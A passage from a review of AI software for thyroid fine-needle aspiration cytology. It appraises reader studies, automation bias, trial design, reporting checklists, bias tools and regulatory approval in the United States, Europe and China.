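| AI-TFNA | 149 whole slides | 3 junior | 73.8% | 81.7% | 75.2% |
| AI-TFNA | The same 149 slides | 2 senior | Not in the main text | 2.7 points higher | 75.2% |
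| Lee and colleagues | 1,031 image patches | 3 experienced | 88.9% | 95.8% | 99.7% |

With ThyroPower, the junior cytologists' specificity rose from 0.887 (95% interval 0.844–0.922) to 0.993 (0.974–0.999). The abstract doesn't give their sensitivity, but the published intervals allow an estimate. The intervals fit 537 readings, the number of nodules in the prospective arm, with about 275 of the nodules benign. On those numbers, most of the benefit was in fewer false positives, which fell from 31 to 2. Missed positives fell from 35 to 26, which raised sensitivity from about 87% to 90%.

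The abstract doesn't give the order of reading or any washout period, so practice may account for part of the gain, though practice seems unlikely to have removed 29 of 31 false positives. The choice of cases may matter more. If these were the prospective nodules, they came from the hospital where ThyroPower was developed, and the program had an unusually high AUROC on them, so the juniors were getting its help under close to the best conditions.

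*Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* describes AI-TFNA's reader study in more detail. The five cytologists assigned Bethesda categories to slides from Nanfang Hospital, one of the training hospitals, without any clinical information. Three weeks later they read the slides again with the program. The juniors' correct readings rose from 330 to 365 out of 447. The seniors gained eight correct readings out of 298, or four slides each.

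All five readers worked unaided first, so the design can't separate practice from the program's help. Practice could easily explain the seniors' four slides, especially as experts in the Cibas study changed 17% to 40% of their own diagnoses on rereading. The juniors' gain of 7.8 points is harder to dismiss, but it is also surprisingly large. Suppose a reader adopts the program's answer on a share f of the slides where the two disagree, without judging which is right. The reader's accuracy then changes by

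f × (program's accuracy − reader's accuracy)

Here that is at most 1.3 points, because the program alone was barely better than the juniors. Either the juniors were good at telling when the program was right, perhaps because it marked the abnormal cells for them to check, or something other than the program helped them. A second group of juniors who read the slides twice without the program would have shown which explanation was right.

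The published intervals for the juniors are 69.75–77.90% unaided and 78.07–85.24% aided. These don't overlap, but their widths show that the developers treated the 447 readings as independent, even though different juniors read the same slides.

Reading was also faster with the program. The seniors' average time fell from 150 to 73 seconds a slide and the juniors' from 186 to 96. The program itself needs 101.5 seconds a slide, longer than an aided senior took, so it must have finished before the timing of the cytologist began. A second reading is also probably quicker than a first, even without the program. Taken at face value, the saving of 76 to 90 seconds a slide would save a laboratory that reads 500 slides a year 11 or 12 hours annually, before subtracting the time spent scanning.

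Lee and colleagues used patches rather than whole slides, and every patch showed either papillary carcinoma (about half) or a benign lesion, so the readers didn't have to search a slide, judge whether it had enough cells, or consider an indeterminate category. According to Healio's *AI model highly accurate in determining malignancy of thyroid nodule images* (2024), the readers' average sensitivity rose from 87.3% to 95.2% with the software, and their specificity from 90.6% to 96.3%. Agreement between them also improved, from 0.64 to 0.84. The team says the program's performance can't be guaranteed in cases that need more comprehensive judgement, and asks for external validation, preferably on whole slides.

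The program's own score is a bigger problem, because it made three errors on the 1,031 patches in the reader study but 26 on the 507 patches in its test set. That difference is far too large to be chance. Its 99.71% accuracy in the reader study almost matches its 99.72% on the training images. The most likely explanation is that many of the reader study's patches came from slides used in training, or were training patches themselves.

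If so, the readers used a more accurate program than any hospital would get. Their accuracy rose by 6.9 points, which is 63% of the difference between their unaided accuracy and the program's. By the formula above, they would have gained about 3.8 points from a program that was 94.9% accurate if they had followed it equally often.

In *Use of Machine Learning-Based Software for the Screening of Thyroid Cytopathology*, the program selected slide regions for a cytopathologist to review and gave no diagnosis. The cytopathologist diagnosed 109 consecutive aspirates from whole-slide images and, 117 days later, diagnosed them again from galleries of 100 regions that the program had picked from each slide. The two sets of diagnoses agreed almost perfectly (weighted kappa 0.924).

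The consecutive cases and long washout are strengths, but the study had only one reader and measured agreement with that reader's earlier opinion, not accuracy. A reader also cannot tell from a gallery whether the program overlooked a group of cells. Li and Wang want this kind of prescreening tested for false reassurance and review time, and on inadequate or sparsely cellular aspirates, before laboratories use it routinely.

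### When the program is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. It can make a cytologist miss something that the program didn't flag (an omission error) or adopt a wrong diagnosis that the program proposed (a commission error). Both kinds of error can go unnoticed when average accuracy rises.

To measure it, a study records the cytologist's first opinion, the program's output and the final opinion, and compares all three with the right answer. Here is an invented example with 1,000 slides:

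| First opinion | Program | Slides | Final opinion right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 780 | 780 |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 120 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 910 |

With the program, the cytologist corrected 80 errors but gave up 20 correct diagnoses, raising accuracy from 85% to 91%. Those 20 are 2% of all readings but 29% of the 70 in which the program could have misled the cytologist, so a published rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The study should also separate the lost diagnoses by type, because changing a cancer to benign usually does more harm than the reverse.

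In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the help of a program. Overall performance improved, but wrong output from the program overturned correct first opinions at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

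Some of the 7% may not be automation bias. Experts change their minds between readings even without a program, and with two weeks between the opinions, some of those changes would look like effects of the program. Showing the output straight after the first opinion avoids this problem, but it may make readers defend what they have just written down. It also doesn't test the common arrangement in which the output is on the screen from the start. A group that reads twice unaided would show how much change to expect by chance.

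If the program gives a probability, a finer measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (program's estimate − first estimate)

A cytologist who puts the risk of cancer at 20%, sees 60% from the program and settles on 40% has given the program's figure a weight of 0.5. People typically give advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with a program gave its advice a weight of 0.54. In Rosbach and colleagues' own experiment, pathologists gave the program's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate. More experienced pathologists relied on it less.

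Wrong output can do much more damage than these figures suggest. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% and very experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters chose the errors and set a high error rate of 30%, so the experiment shows how far wrong suggestions can mislead readers more than how often they do.

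In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, a study of liver cancer, unaided pathologists were right on 76% of the most difficult cases. With the program, they were right on 95% of those where its prediction was correct and 31% of those where it was wrong. Comparing the 31% with the 76% probably exaggerates the harm, because cases that a program gets wrong tend to be hard for people too. A fair comparison would use the same pathologists' unaided accuracy on the cases the program got wrong. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, compared accuracy before and after the feedback. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the program was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

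This makes performance shift more dangerous. If a program is right on a share p of slides, and readers gain G points when it is right and lose L when it is wrong, their average gain is p·G − (1 − p)·L. The ThyroidEffi network was right for 88% of patients at its home hospital in Hanoi and 69% at Hung Viet. With G = 13 and L = 10, roughly the radiography students' figures, readers would gain about 10 points at the home hospital and 6 at Hung Viet. With L = 60, as for the inexperienced mammogram readers, they would gain about 4 points at the home hospital and lose 10 at Hung Viet. The values of G and L come from other kinds of images, so these results are only illustrative, but a program that helps cytologists where it was developed could plausibly make their diagnoses worse elsewhere.

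In the larynx study, the program raised the pathologists' average sensitivity for invasive carcinoma from 83% to 89%. But in 19 of the 312 aided readings of carcinoma slides, both the program and the pathologist missed the cancer. These 19 errors came from only six cases, and in four of them pathologists had found the carcinoma when reading unaided. The program had displayed a low confidence score on all six. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues report that the less experienced pathologists followed the program anyway, while the specialists who erred chose a less harmful diagnosis. Displaying a confidence score is therefore not enough to prevent such errors. A laboratory could instead hide the program's diagnosis when confidence is low, but Pham Ngoc's result at Hung Viet shows that a program can also be wrong with a high confidence score on another hospital's images.

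### From silent running to a randomised trial

Reader studies take place outside the clinic and don't affect patients' care. The next step is usually to run the program on every new slide without showing cytologists the output. This shows how often the program fails on a slide, whether its results arrive in time, and how many reports it would contradict. Cytologists don't see the results, so it can't show automation bias.

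In early live use, a few cytologists see the software's output while reporting real cases. The laboratory can log the cytologist's first opinion, the output and the final report for each slide. As a safeguard, another cytologist can read some of the slides without the software. This stage is meant to show how cytologists use the software. They may open it only for difficult slides, or stop examining slides that it marks as benign. DECIDE-AI is the reporting guideline for such studies.

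Edström, Makouei and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI collaboration for ultrasound diagnosis of thyroid nodules*, gave 20 operators, from medical students to experienced physicians, 30 minutes of training on a commercial program. All of them scanned the same five patients. Athreya, Radhachandran and colleagues (2026), in *The human variable*, a commentary on the trial, count 11 changes to biopsy recommendations after operators saw the program's output. Four changes corrected a missed cancer, four dropped a correct recommendation to biopsy, and three added an unnecessary one. Average accuracy was 69.8% before operators saw the output and 69.3% after.

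The trial had only five patients, one of whom had cancer, so it can't show whether the program helps in general. It does show why it is useful to count changes in both directions, because judging by the averages alone, the output would seem to have had no effect. The program's own accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% among the experienced physicians, because each operator supplied the image it analysed. This variation is less of a problem in cytology, where every reader can be given the same scanned slide, but the person who takes and spreads the aspirate still affects what is on it.

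None of the thyroid cytology studies described here randomised patients or followed them after an aided reading. ThyroPower's prospective arm enrolled new patients, but its published outcomes are measures of accuracy. In November 2026, Su and colleagues thought the clinical usefulness of these programs still had to be established through their effects on repeat sampling, molecular testing and diagnostic surgery.

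Estimates of avoided procedures are no substitute for counts of procedures avoided in practice. Su and colleagues describe ThyGPT, an ultrasound assistant that raised six radiologists' average AUROC from 0.805 to 0.908. Under the study's own management rules, the share of nodules recommended for aspiration would have fallen from 64.2% to 23.3%. The researchers calculated this from old scans, so no patient avoided aspiration as a result. In practice, a doctor may aspirate a nodule anyway because it is growing or the patient is worried.

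A randomised trial would compare the usual pathway with the same pathway plus the program. If each patient's slide were allocated at random to aided or unaided reading, a cytologist who learned from the program on aided slides might read the unaided ones differently, which would shrink the measured effect. Allocating whole laboratories at random avoids this but needs many more patients.

Suppose 10% of aspirated patients have an operation that finds only benign tissue, and the program might cut this to 7%. A trial that randomised individual patients would need about 1,350 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomising laboratories with 200 patients each would multiply the total by 1 + 199ρ, where ρ measures how alike patients at one laboratory are. With ρ = 0.01, the trial would need roughly 8,100 patients at 40 laboratories.

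The trial would also have to show that avoiding operations didn't lead to more missed cancers. If 2% of patients have a cancer that the first report missed, ruling out a rise of one percentage point would take about 2,400 patients in each group, followed for years. A link to a cancer registry would make this affordable. Randomisation helps with partial verification because similar patients go without surgery in both groups at the start, so any later difference in cancers comes from the pathway.

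Turnaround is the easiest outcome to measure. It is the time from aspiration to a report that settles what to do next. Reading a slide 76 seconds faster will hardly shorten it, but having fewer inadequate or indeterminate reports could, because each may lead to a repeat aspiration. Repeat aspirations are also common enough for a fairly small trial to detect a change in their frequency.

The number of cancers found is the easiest outcome to misread, because counting each one as a success would make overdiagnosis look like a benefit. The trial should instead record the cancers that were advanced at diagnosis or needed more extensive treatment because of a delay. These will be rare, so even a large trial may leave the comparison between its arms uncertain.

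## Standards for evidence, reporting and approval

A hospital that wants a slide-reading program for thyroid aspirates has no randomised trial to consult, so it has to rely on accuracy studies and the program's legal status. Four kinds of standard bear on this decision. Reporting checklists set out the details that researchers should publish. Appraisal tools help readers judge whether a study's design probably distorted its results. Laboratory rules set out how to check that pathologists can diagnose from a scan as reliably as from glass. Legal approval allows a company to sell a product for a stated use. A study or product can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a paper can fully describe a badly designed test, and a regulator can approve a program that doesn't help cytologists.

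### Reporting checklists

Four reporting checklists cover most of the studies that a thyroid program needs. TRIPOD+AI is for studies that build and test a prediction model, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI for the first live use with patients and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. Li and Wang recommend all four for thyroid research, each at its own stage. Nearly all thyroid cytology studies so far fall under TRIPOD+AI or STARD-AI.

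STARD-AI extends STARD, an older checklist for studies of all kinds of diagnostic tests. Authors who follow it state whether their patients formed a consecutive series, whether they fixed the threshold in advance, and how they handled cases that gave no usable result. They also account for every patient in a flow diagram and include a table comparing test results with the reference standard.

Such details would clarify several unclear points in the thyroid literature. *Cytological Classification Diagnosis for Thyroid Nodules via Multimodal Model Deep Learning* reports testing AI-TFNA internally on 13,939 slides, but the separate tests it lists add up to 15,103. Some slides may have been used in two tests, or the developers may have counted one slide scanned on four machines as four slides. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so it is unclear how much independent evidence the study contains.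 A table comparing AI-TFNA's results with histology would also show whether the 96.50% is an accuracy or a sensitivity.

TRIPOD+AI covers calibration, variation in performance between hospitals, and access to code and data. AI-TFNA's developers do fairly well on access, as they have put their training code online and offer the data to accredited researchers on request. Both checklists also cover funding and competing interests. The AI-TFNA paper lists two Guangzhou companies, F.Q. Pathotech and Huayin Health Medical Group, among its affiliations, but the authors declare no conflict of interest. They may have had a good reason, but a buyer would want to know whether either company plans to sell the program.

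Under DECIDE-AI, researchers running a live study report how the program fits into the laboratory's routine, how they trained the cytologists, how often cytologists overruled the program and what errors followed. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers running a trial also report the program's exact version and how they handled unsuitable input. For thyroid aspirates, this means stating what happened to blurred scans and slides with too few cells, because leaving those patients out would make the program look better than it is.

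### Judging the risk of bias

Readers, especially those who write systematic reviews, can use appraisal tools such as PROBAST+AI for prediction models and the QUADAS tools for diagnostic accuracy studies. The reader answers a set of questions about a study and rates the risk of bias in each area as low, high or unclear. The reader separately judges applicability, meaning whether the patients and setting resemble those the reader cares about.

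QUADAS-2, the version in widest use, covers four areas. Applied to AI-TFNA's comparison with histology, it gives the following ratings.

| Area | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of patients | High risk | Only operated patients in categories II, V and VI |
| Conduct of the test | Unclear | Same hospitals as the training slides; the main text does not describe a split by patient |
| Reference standard | Low risk | Histology, from pathologists who had presumably not seen the program's output |
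| Flow and timing | High risk | Patients without surgery had no reference standard and dropped out |

A single score would be misleading, as the table shows. The study used histology, the best available reference standard for these nodules, but is still at high risk of bias because of which patients received it.

PROBAST+AI has separate questions for developing a model and for evaluating it. Its four areas are the participants and data sources, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. Thyroid studies often go wrong in the analysis. VandeHaar and colleagues describe a program that classified 41,324 cell nuclei from 447 patients, with half of the nuclei set aside for testing. Its sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.6%. The researchers did not split the data by slide, so nuclei from one patient could be in both the training and test sets, and a reader using PROBAST+AI would rate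 the analysis at high risk of bias. ThyroPower's confidence intervals seem to treat several slides from one patient as independent, which would also count against its analysis, though less heavily.

These ratings require judgement, so reviewers normally work in pairs and settle any disagreements. Li and Wang recommend PROBAST+AI but did not rate the thyroid studies in their own review.

### Rules for digital slides

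A program needs scans of adequate quality. The College of American Pathologists, which accredits laboratories, has a guideline for diagnosing from scans instead of glass slides. The laboratory takes at least 60 cases typical of its work, and the same pathologist diagnoses each from the glass slide and from the scan, at least two weeks apart. If the two diagnoses agree in fewer than 95% of cases, the laboratory should find the cause and correct it.

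Sixty cases give only a rough estimate of agreement. If 57 of the 60 agree, exactly 95%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 98%. Even experts who reread the same thyroid slides repeat their own Bethesda category far less than 95% of the time, so a laboratory that required the same category on both readings would fall short of 95% even if it compared glass slides with glass slides. It needs to count only disagreements that would change the patient's management.

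The most direct evidence on scanned thyroid cytology slides comes from Italy. Marletta, Salatiello and colleagues (2023), in *Delphi expert consensus for whole slide imaging in thyroid cytopathology*, note that the American guideline still regarded cytology as "immature" for diagnosis from scans. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer successive questionnaires anonymously, to find out whether specialists agreed. Seven centres supplied 80 slides, one per case, of which 71 were smears. Six pathologists scored each scan from 1 (totally unable to judge) to 5 (as good as a microscope) on five features and on their confidence in a diagnosis.

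The average score was 4.27. It was highest for judging the number of cells (4.69) and lowest for nuclear detail (3.9), which matters most for papillary carcinoma. The pathologists' confidence was 3 or more in 457 of 480 ratings (95.2%). This is not comparable with the 95% in the American guideline, which concerns agreement between diagnoses, although Marletta and colleagues present the two figures as in line. The study did not test whether the pathologists reached the same diagnosis from the scan as from the glass slide.

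Marletta and colleagues also attribute 74% of the 23 low-confidence ratings to two badly scanned slides. That can't be right, because six pathologists could give two slides at most 12 ratings, or 52% of the 23. Without those slides, at least 2.4% of the ratings would still be low, slightly more than the "less than 2%" they report. The correction is small, and the scans do seem to have been good.

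The scans were better than those most laboratories produce. The team chose the most representative slide from each case and combined 30 planes of focus, with files of up to 3.2 gigabytes, so the result doesn't support reading ordinary single-plane scans. The readers were also people, who can recognise a blurred cell and ask for the glass slide, so a classifier needs its own test on the same scans.

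The American Society of Cytopathology's task force published two papers in 2024, one with recommendations for bringing digital cytology into routine work and the other on AI. These are advice to laboratories and do not license any product.

### Legal approval in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. Most companies use the 510(k) route, showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. For a new kind of product with low or moderate risk, a company makes a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, this creates a new category, and later products in that category can use the first as their predicate. High-risk products need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

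The FDA had almost certainly cleared no thyroid cytology classifier by spring 2026. Cipriano (2026), in *AI tools expand in thyroid cancer diagnosis*, reports that a review by the endocrinologist Johnson Thomas and the radiologist Franklin Tessler found no AI tool cleared or approved for thyroid cytology or histology images. She doesn't name a country for this finding, but the products she discusses have FDA clearance. *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, counts 51 FDA-authorised devices with machine learning in fields related to pathology, of which only seven analyse whole-slide images. Four of those date from 2004 to 2009 and score tissue stained for particular proteins, and the other three are for prostate cancer. Li and Wang checked official sources in September 2026, and the cleared thyroid products they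 name are all for ultrasound.

Cervical cytology is further ahead than thyroid cytology. In January 2024 the FDA authorised Hologic's Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which helps laboratory staff interpret ThinPrep cervical smear tests, through a De Novo request. Computers have screened enormous numbers of cervical slides since the 1990s, so companies had a market and experience with regulators. Research groups were building thyroid classifiers at about the same time, according to VandeHaar and colleagues, but had no comparable screening programme to supply the slides.

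Genius is authorised only for cervical slides, although some laboratories also use ThinPrep for thyroid aspirates. A company developing a thyroid program could not easily use Genius as a predicate, because a 510(k) requires the same intended use, and screening healthy women for cervical abnormalities is a different use from assessing a known nodule. The first thyroid program will therefore probably need a De Novo request.

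A thyroid program will also need evidence about its slides and scanners. The FDA reviews pathology slide software as part of a laboratory test on a human specimen, whereas it reviews software that reads X-rays as a stand-alone program. Innolitics reports that FDA reviewers consider the stains, the scanners and the differences between the pathologists who set the reference standard. The authorisation of Paige Prostate, the first of the three prostate programs, limits it to named scanners and specified staining and magnification. Under similar limits, a thyroid program tested only on SurePath slides with Papanicolaou stain could not be marketed for Diff-Quik smears.

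Programs without FDA clearance may still be in use. Thomas told Cipriano that many pathology laboratories already use AI to assess slides, though the cost of scanners and software holds others back. American laboratories can also offer their own tests without FDA clearance, which is how the gene tests Afirma and ThyroSeq reached patients. It is less clear whether a slide-reading program could follow that route, especially if a company sells it to many laboratories.

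### What clearance has meant for thyroid ultrasound

By March 2026 the FDA had cleared six AI platforms for thyroid ultrasound. They include S-Detect, which was the first, Koios DS, which estimates risk from regions that the user selects, and See-Mode Technologies' SMART-T, which finds nodules and drafts a report for a clinician to review. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Software for Thyroid Ultrasound* (Hall, 2024) reports that See-Mode received clearance in September 2024 and cited a study in which several readers found and described nodules better with the software.

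The published evidence for these products is modest. Among 172 nodules, Koios DS raised readers' AUROC from 0.776 to 0.817, sensitivity from 82% to 86% and specificity from 38% to 45%. In a second study, of 28 indeterminate nodules, it cut the number that met the criteria for biopsy from 24 to 10 and still flagged six of the seven cancers for biopsy. The 95% interval for that sensitivity is 49% to 97%, so the study can't establish that skipping the other biopsies was safe. In a prospective study of 312 nodules, S-Detect had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 56%, and cut unnecessary biopsies by up to 28% compared with residents' decisions.

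Edström's live trial also used S-Detect. It found no gain in average accuracy but had too few patients to refute the larger study. Together, the two studies show that a product can have regulatory clearance and good accuracy figures while its effect on doctors' decisions is still unsettled.

Regulatory clearance has not led to wide use of thyroid ultrasound software. Thomas blames awkward workflows, uncertain financial returns and a lack of prospective, independent validation in the places where doctors do most thyroid ultrasound. Tessler told Cipriano that the evidence would have to come from independent trials, not company-sponsored ones, and wants direct comparisons between products. Thyroid cytology programs will probably face the same obstacles and also the price of a slide scanner.

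### Changing a program after approval

An approved program soon needs changes, such as support for a new scanner or training on more slides. Until recently, a significant change usually meant a new application. The FDA now lets a company include a predetermined change control plan in its original application and then make the planned changes without applying again. Under the August 2025 guidance, as Li and Wang describe it, the plan covers the intended modifications, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. Koios DS 3.8, cleared on 2 July 2026, has such a plan.

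AISight Dx, software for viewing pathology slides, also has a plan that covers new scanners, displays, file formats and browsers, according to Medical Device Network. A thyroid classifier would need a stricter protocol for a new scanner, because a program with a fixed threshold cannot adapt to slightly paler nuclei as a pathologist can.

A good protocol would scan the same slides on the old and new scanners. Suppose that the program's sensitivity is 90% on both, that its answers differ between them on 6% of positive slides, and that the company must rule out a loss of five percentage points in sensitivity. Scanning about 190 positive slides on both scanners would give an 80% chance of ruling out that loss. If each scanner were tested on different slides, the company would need about 565 positive slides per scanner.

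A change plan doesn't allow a program to keep learning freely in use. The plan would have to include the fine-tuning at each hospital that Youssef and colleagues propose, and a test that each hospital's version must pass. The guidance allows versions to differ between sites, but a company would have to design that test before seeing any of the hospitals' data.

### Europe and China

Two European laws apply to a slide-reading program. The In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on specimens from the body and puts tests for diagnosing cancer in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. An independent organisation called a notified body therefore has to assess the evidence before the company can apply the CE mark and sell the product. The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI products that already need this kind of outside assessment, so a thyroid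 classifier would probably count as high-risk.

According to the European Commission's July 2026 update, the AI Act's high-risk rules will apply to such products from 2 August 2028, a year later than the Act originally set. Li and Wang point out that the delay doesn't suspend the existing medical device rules, and advise companies to plan for both sets of rules together. The AI Act's requirements cover risk management, data quality, records, human oversight and monitoring.

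The AI Act's rules on data could matter a good deal for thyroid programs. Training and test data must take account of where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires. European pathologists diagnose NIFTP much more often than Asian ones, probably in large part because they apply the criteria differently. A company that trained its program on Asian slides would therefore have to show that its labels suit European practice.

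A hospital that builds its own classifier can sometimes use it without a CE mark, under an IVDR exemption for devices that health institutions make for their own use. Approval in one jurisdiction doesn't carry over to another. For example, Koios obtained a CE mark for its thyroid and breast ultrasound software separately from its American clearance (AuntMinnieEurope, *Koios secures CE Mark for cancer diagnosis ultrasound software*).

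In China, the National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) registers devices in three classes. Its 2021 rules place AI software in class III, the strictest, if it gives diagnostic advice using algorithms without a long record of medical use. Neither the AI-TFNA paper nor the abstract of the ThyroPower study mentions registration. The AI-TFNA paper describes most systems of its kind as still experimental.

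Public lists are of limited help in checking whether a product is registered. The Beijing Municipal Medical Products Administration's *北京市创新、优先及人工智能医疗器械产品名单* (2025) covers innovative, priority and AI devices from Beijing firms. The companies whose staff co-wrote the ThyroPower and AI-TFNA papers are in Guangzhou, so their products would not appear on it. A hospital should ask the seller for the registration certificate and check that it names thyroid aspirates.

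Chinese specialists have gone further with ultrasound. Three professional groups issued *人工智能辅助甲状腺结节超声管理专家共识* (2026), an expert consensus on AI-assisted ultrasound for thyroid nodules, citing the growing number of AI products as a reason for common rules.

### Three systems against ten demands

The checklists, appraisal tools and regulators have many requirements in common. The table lists the main ones and applies them to ThyroPower, AI-TFNA and ThyroidEffi. Abstracts are short, so "not in the abstract" doesn't mean that the researchers skipped a step. The entries for ThyroidEffi include Pham Ngoc's 2026 follow-up.

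| Demand | ThyroPower | AI-TFNA | ThyroidEffi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intended use | Partly met: helps cytologists assign Bethesda categories; users and slide types not in the abstract | Partly met: supports pathologists, but has no output for III or IV | Partly met: three classes that guide treatment in Vietnam |
| Consecutive patients | Not in the abstract | Not in the main text | Probably not met: round numbers suggest quotas |
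| Held-out centres | Met: three hospitals | Met: four centres, one with about 70% of the slides | Partly met: one hospital |
| Suitable reference standard | Partly met: cytologists' categories | Partly met: histology for some operated patients, otherwise cytologists' categories | Partly met: cytologists' categories |
| Threshold fixed in advance | Not in the abstract | Partly met: fixed rule for inadequate slides | Met in the follow-up, for referring cases |
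| Results by centre and category | Partly met: by centre, with categories grouped | Partly met: by centre, with categories mostly grouped | Met for its three classes |
| Calibration | Not in the abstract | Not in the main text | Not in the abstract |
| Prospective test | Partly met: new patients, at the development hospital | Partly met: external slides later than the training slides | Partly met: later patients, but probable quotas |
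| Reader test | Partly met: junior cytologists only | Partly met: five readers, always unaided first | Not in the abstract |
| Monitoring plan | Not in the abstract | Not in the main text | Not in the abstract |

All three teams tested their programs at hospitals that had not supplied training slides, which many earlier thyroid studies did not do. Calibration and monitoring are the weakest areas. The confident errors in Pham Ngoc's follow-up are also a reason to doubt ThyroidEffi's calibration at hospitals outside its training data.

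The main results for AI-TFNA and ThyroidEffi come from slides in categories II, V and VI. A laboratory can pick out those slides only after a cytologist has read all of them, so the tests don't match the intended use of reading a new aspirate. Pham-Ngoc and colleagues chose their classes because each leads to a different treatment decision. That is a sensible way to design the output, but it gives a laboratory no guidance on category III slides. ThyroPower's AUROC for category III and above includes the indeterminate slides but leaves out the inadequate ones in category I.

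The ThyroPower and AI-TFNA teams could fill some of the gaps without recruiting anyone, because they already have their programs' scores for thousands of slides from several hospitals. They could publish calibration curves and separate counts for each Bethesda category at each hospital, if these are not already in the full papers or supplements. AI-TFNA's team could also break these results down by histology for its 1,884 operated patients. Enrolling consecutive patients, testing a program fixed beforehand and running a better reader study would require new work.

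### Whether completed checklists make a tool useful

A team can complete a checklist and still produce a program that helps nobody, and Li and Wang agree that a completed checklist doesn't certify clinical usefulness. Checklists may also do some harm if editors and buyers treat them as a seal of quality, because authors then have a reason to give the expected answers. For example, authors can easily claim that they fixed the threshold in advance, and readers usually can't verify it.

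Good reporting makes it easier for hospitals to judge a program. Hirokawa's paper gives enough figures for readers to work out that the network is nearly useless for category III nodules, so a hospital could rule it out for this purpose in a few minutes. A hospital considering AI-TFNA would have to write to the developers, because readers can't tell from the paper's main text what the 96.50% measures.

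Reporting checklists can't verify what a team states, but that is a poor reason to drop them. If a team registers its protocol, with the program's version and threshold, before it collects the first slide, readers can check some of these statements by comparing the plan with the paper. A hospital can also test the result directly by running the program on its own slides, which doesn't depend on how honestly the team filled in the checklist.

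Choosing the target is a harder problem. A study could satisfy STARD-AI, have a low risk of bias and lead to approval in three jurisdictions, all with histological cancer as its reference standard. Patients could still be worse off if most of the extra cancers the program found were overdiagnosed. Li and Wang point out that repeating the test at more hospitals with the same endpoint can't correct this. They want studies of indeterminate nodules to measure diagnostic operations avoided, significant cancers diagnosed late, complications, anxiety and cost. A thyroid program's statement of intended use should include those outcomes from the start, because it determines what the company has to prove.
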